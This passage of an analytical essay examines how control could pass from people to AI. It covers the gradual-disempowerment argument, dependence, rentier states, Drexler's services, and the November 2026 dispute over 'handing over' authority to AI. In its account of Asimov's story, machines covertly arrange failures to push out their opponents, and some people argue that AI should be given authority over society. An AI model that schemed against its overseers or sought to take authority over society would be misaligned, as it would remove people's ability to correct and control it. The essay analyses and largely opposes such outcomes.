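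More than a year later, AI still seemed to play no working part in awarding contracts. An October 2026 headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* quotes the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as saying that procurement would begin using it that autumn. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated government notice, gives the target as autumn of the following year.

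Diella was still in post in November. In a video message, it presented a plan to centralise government purchasing, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama announced that a second assistant, Gjoni, would join it, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

The people who choose Diella's data and rules have more power than Diella does. El País reports that prosecutors put the head of the agency that built it, and her deputy, under house arrest in an investigation that includes allegations of tender rigging.

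Otto von Bismarck's career shows how much depends on *b*. He ran Prussian and then German policy for nearly three decades, although the king could dismiss him at any time. Wilhelm I often disagreed with him but gave way when Bismarck threatened to resign, because he did not want to govern without him. His grandson Wilhelm II was willing to accept the loss of Bismarck and forced him out in 1890, although the minister was as able as before and the constitution was the same.

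In Isaac Asimov's story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), computers called the Machines plan the world economy. People hold every office and may ignore the Machines' advice. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, investigates small failures, such as a delayed canal, and suspects that opponents of the Machines are disobeying them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines expected this and arranged the failures so that those opponents would lose their positions. Because the Machines plan around any disobedience, nobody can overrule them, no matter what a person is willing to sacrifice. The Machines are in control, although nobody has lost a legal right and most people are better off.

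### The argument for a gradual loss of control

Asimov's Machines scheme a little. The modern argument doesn't need them to:

1. Machines come to make better decisions than people on more and more matters.
2. Companies and states that delegate those decisions do better than rivals that do not.
3. Delegation therefore spreads, even among people who would rather decide for themselves.
4. People come to depend on the machines, until taking the decisions back would cost more than they would bear.
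5. Control has then passed to machines, though no machine tried to take it.

AI could also gain control by deliberately seizing power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes expected paths to losing control, ranging from a sudden hostile takeover by one system to people gradually ceding control as machines replace them. A seizure requires a system whose goals conflict with people's and that acts on those goals, whereas the gradual route could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Growiec and Prettner likewise separate the economic reasons to expect an AI takeover from the technical ones. Making each system obedient would help prevent a seizure but would not stop obedient systems from displacing people, so the two routes need different remedies. They can also combine, because a society that depends on its machines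 has fewer ways to resist a hostile one.

### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the gradual route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that large social systems serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer the systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems also need people. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society whose systems didn't need people.

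A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens productive, so it pays for schools and roads. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and officials, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. A company needs workers, and customers who can afford its products. Ideas need people's attention to spread, and an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If machines took over these roles, governments, companies and ideologies could carry on without people, and people would have less leverage when they deliberately tried to steer them, since a strike, for example, has no effect on a factory without workers.

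Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may be unable to meet their basic needs.

| System | What ties it to people now | Relative form | Absolute form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour receives about 60% of US output, and consumer spending is about 70% of it | People are well off, but direct a shrinking share of production | Machines outbid people for land, energy and materials |
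| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and willing compliance | Elections continue, but machines draft and apply much of the law | The state treats people as a risk to manage, under rules they cannot follow |
| Culture | Ideas need people to adopt them and pass them on | Human art thrives but has little influence | Machines spread ideas that people cannot understand or that harm them |

The relative form could be hard to notice because growth, public services and crime figures might all improve. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways livelier than ever but have little influence on the states around them.

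Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another, as when a government regulates a market, can just move the problem from one to the other. Suppose machines take most jobs and the state taxes the machines' owners to pay everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on the state, which no longer depends on them. The owners can also use their wealth to influence the government that taxes them.

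In September 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made much the same argument about the state, giving his own views rather than OpenAI's. In *These Parchment Barriers*, he writes that political power has always rested on the cooperation of many people, who served as soldiers and officials and paid taxes. A state with autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres might not need to bargain with its citizens at all.

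The best historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these states depend less on their citizens and so respond less to them. But researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth hinders democracy, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that it generally does not. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also complicate the argument, because they do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote.

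These examples suggest that political rights can outlast the economic need that helped create them, but they do not show that rights would survive if the state needed nobody. Norway still depends on its soldiers, nurses and taxpayers, and pensioners have working children who would object if the state abandoned them.

### How dependence grows

Kulveit and colleagues explain why systems might stop serving people, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) concentrates on why people might be unable to reverse the change. In its account, machines begin with emails and administration, then supervise departments and supply chains. They speed up business so much that people need more machines to keep pace. Eventually essential services run on AI, and people have lost the skills to run them. Each step towards this dependence looks sensible because it saves time or money.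 Turing imagined that people could keep machines subservient by turning off the power, but *Superintelligence Strategy* compares a future AI infrastructure to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without enormous harm.

Giving work back to people gets harder as fewer of them know how to do it. Suppose a tax office with 100 trained assessors gives their work to a machine, stops hiring and loses 10% of its remaining assessors each year. After 22 years about 10 are left. If the office then starts rebuilding and each assessor can train two others a year, their number triples annually and is back to 100 in a little over two years. After 44 years only one assessor is left, and rebuilding takes just over four years. Once the last one has gone, people have to learn the work from the records, if they can follow them.

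Going back therefore becomes harder slowly for decades, and then suddenly much harder. In this example, a fairly cheap safeguard would be to always keep 10 assessors in practice, which would cost a tenth of the office's old wage bill and let it rebuild in about two years. But a firm under pressure from competitors may see those 10 salaries as an obvious saving. Kulveit and colleagues add that skills could disappear before machines take over, since few people will train for a job they expect to vanish.

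So far, AI companies can stop without unacceptable losses. After its security incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. But pausing work on the next system is easier than withdrawing one that hospitals and banks already use. A better test of whether AI can still be withdrawn would be for a large organisation to run without it for a week and measure what went wrong.

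Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because machine capabilities grow so much faster than people's. This difference would make it harder for people to win back control in a contest with machines. It matters less if the machines are obedient and would let people switch them off. The obstacle then is how much people would lose by living without them.

### Intelligence and power

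In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the start of the argument, saying that people should worry about power rather than intelligence. In their view, intelligence matters for control only so far as it gives power, the ability to change the world, which also depends on money, equipment, legal authority and other people's cooperation. They also think that chance leaves little room to beat people at some important tasks, and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

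Their distinction is right, so a machine's ability to abstract does not directly imply that it will rule. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not give a machine any more authority over a city's water supply. But the gradual argument is that people will give machines power because the machines' decisions are useful, much as Wilhelm I gave power to Bismarck. This does not assume that intelligence is power. Machines also do not have to be better than people at everything. Lenders would use a machine that was only slightly worse than people at deciding on loans if it was a thousand times cheaper.

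The objection is stronger against claims about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that technologies spread only as fast as organisations change. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine.

Competition alone could also be slow. Suppose firms that delegate decisions to AI produce 1% of an industry's output, and the ratio of their output to everyone else's rises by 5% a year. They would need 94 years to reach half the market, or 25 years if the ratio rose by 20% a year. Delegation can spread much faster if managers copy successful rivals.

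Software companies have changed far more quickly than factories did. Anthropic said in its filing for its stock market debut that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. But an AI company is an unusually favourable case, because its staff know the tools well and can test code easily. Hospitals, courts and ministries will probably be much slower. Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems and write rules, but the process still ends in the same place if each step remains worthwhile.

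### Services that do not form an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent with plans for the world. It could instead be many separate services. One might design bridges, another translate and a third check the other two, each finishing its task within a fixed budget. Even building better AI could be done by a set of services. Together the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, but none would have lasting goals of its own.

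Developers have since moved some way from Drexler's view, because customers want agents that can pursue a goal for hours. But an agent that spends a day writing software still has a limited task, so his view is still a good reason to doubt that machines must end up seeking power.

The objection is weaker against the gradual route, in which no machine has to want anything. If thousands of services set prices, approve loans and draft laws, their combined decisions may determine a country's course even though none of them plans it. People could lose control in this way without any machine gaining it, just as no single trader controls the price of wheat. This is disempowerment, but not quite the rule by machines that people usually imagine.

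Separate services would still matter for the fourth premise. A city can replace its bus-scheduling service without touching its hospitals, and this is easier if several suppliers offer one. Going back is hardest when services depend on each other so closely that no one can remove just one. Governments could require suppliers to keep services separable, as some already do with telephone and electricity networks.

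### Law, ownership and elections

People might also decide not to delegate. Machines cannot own companies in their own right under current law, shareholders can dismiss managers, and voters can elect governments that reserve decisions for people. The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats AI tools for public decisions as high-risk and requires human oversight, as MIR Online notes.

*The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay based on a lecture Ball gave at Harvard in October 2026, describes how owning a company could stop giving people effective control of it. Ball imagines a company whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and decides where to invest, all better than people could even with AI's help. If human involvement only slows the business down, its owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". They still own the company, but any owner who takes back control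 loses money to those who do not.

A legal duty to review decisions can become empty in a similar way. An official who has to approve 2,000 machine decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, so the machine in effect decides, even though the law is satisfied. Limiting the number of cases per official would prevent this, but decisions would take longer or require more staff.

Owners need not give up control, however. A few people could use obedient machines to run companies or states without anyone else's cooperation. Most people would lose power, but humans would still be in control, so the last step of the argument would fail. Ball treats both outcomes as possible. The owners would then face the same choice as Wilhelm I, between leaving matters to a very able minister and accepting the drawbacks of governing without one.

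Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a broader criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He considers this technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. He counters that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause major conflict before it arrives.

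There are already signs of this opposition. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. People may object because of electricity bills and not mind whether humans or machines make decisions, but data centres are a bottleneck for AI whatever the reason for the objection.

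Jedlička is right that a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out opposition. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process and propose ways to strengthen human influence, but they say much more about why such efforts might fail. Jedlička's criticism adds other possible futures but doesn't rule theirs out, since a movement can lose and a conflict between states could speed up delegation to the military. Timing is crucial to both accounts because opposition is most effective while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. A movement that formed only after people had lost that leverage might be too late.

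### The dispute of November 2026

On November 25, 2026, the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) turned this into a public argument between AI companies. It cited people familiar with discussions at Anthropic, who said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. As Mills presented their reasoning, once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compared it to letting cars drive themselves once the statistics show that they are safer.

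Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, he said that people would want AI to take over life-and-death decisions, though society would need time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that AI systems might distribute resources in one possible future economy, perhaps by criteria derived from human values. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

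Rival executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which describes such a handover as a threat. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control and voice would be "a terrible sales pitch". Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

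Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. His post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full, compares government by AI to autocracy. Defenders of autocracy have long said that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but argues that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the same applies to AI.

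He also accused the report of confusing government by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought automating such tasks could save many lives, but wanted limits where it threatened jobs too suddenly or where AI built its own successors without enough supervision. He said other companies sold similar products, and that some of their leaders repeated slogans about human control without doing anything differently. Axios stood by its report.

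The public record supports Amodei's account of his own position. thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* found the post consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest evidence to the contrary was an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which Amodei had not presented. The claim about employees is harder to judge, because it rests on unnamed sources and Amodei's denial concerns his own views. Ball told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them thought it would be good.

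Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is sound, but it does not answer the gradual argument, in which control passes to machines one task at a time. Making laws is clearly government, but setting interest rates, allocating hospital beds and choosing which crimes to investigate are tasks, just as driving a car is, and a government that automated them all would have little left to decide. Altman and Wang, whose companies also sell systems that take over more and more work, face the same difficulty.

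Other critics thought the executives were avoiding the question of whether to build such systems at all. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that democratic control would begin with that decision. thezvi argues that the alternatives to a handover are worse or unstable, except for not building superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI proposes one such alternative, in which people use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. By thezvi's account, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to impose one.

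### Whether control would pass and whether it should

The dispute mixed a forecast with a value judgement. Kulveit and colleagues think that control could well pass to machines and that this would be a catastrophe. Someone else might welcome wise machine rulers but doubt that voters would ever accept them. Evidence about competition and dependence can inform the forecast, but it cannot show that a handover would be right. A good argument against a handover makes one less likely only if people act on it.

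The case for handing over decisions to machines is strongest where everyone agrees on the goal and can measure success. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, so if machines drive more safely than people, letting them drive would save lives. Governments, however, mostly face problems where people disagree about the goal. A machine could predict how a tax would affect growth and poverty, but it could not calculate how much growth people should give up to reduce poverty.

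People who do not understand a decision cannot tell whether it serves them, even if they keep the right to reverse it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

Ball defends human primacy more directly. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued in his lecture that people's history of building civilisation justifies their continued control of it. The article's author agrees but criticises Ball for not explaining what people should use that control for. Ball's remedies, the article reports, might include restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few, or even nationalising the industry. The author objects that this could create a monopoly, keeping control from machines but concentrating it in a few people.

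Much of the benefit of delegation is available without giving up control. Suppose a class of decisions is worth 2 units a year more if sound machines make it, but loses 20 units a year if the machines have a hidden fault, and the chance of such a fault is 10%. If people can take the decisions back after one bad year, the expected gain over 50 years is

0.9 × 2 × 50 − 0.1 × 20 = 88

If they can never take them back, it is

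0.9 × 2 × 50 − 0.1 × 20 × 50 = −10

The machines are equally good in both cases. With these numbers, people should delegate the decisions, but only if they can keep the ability to reverse them. Keeping that ability means paying every year for trained staff and spare systems that may never be needed. A company or country that skips the expense will look more efficient until something goes wrong.
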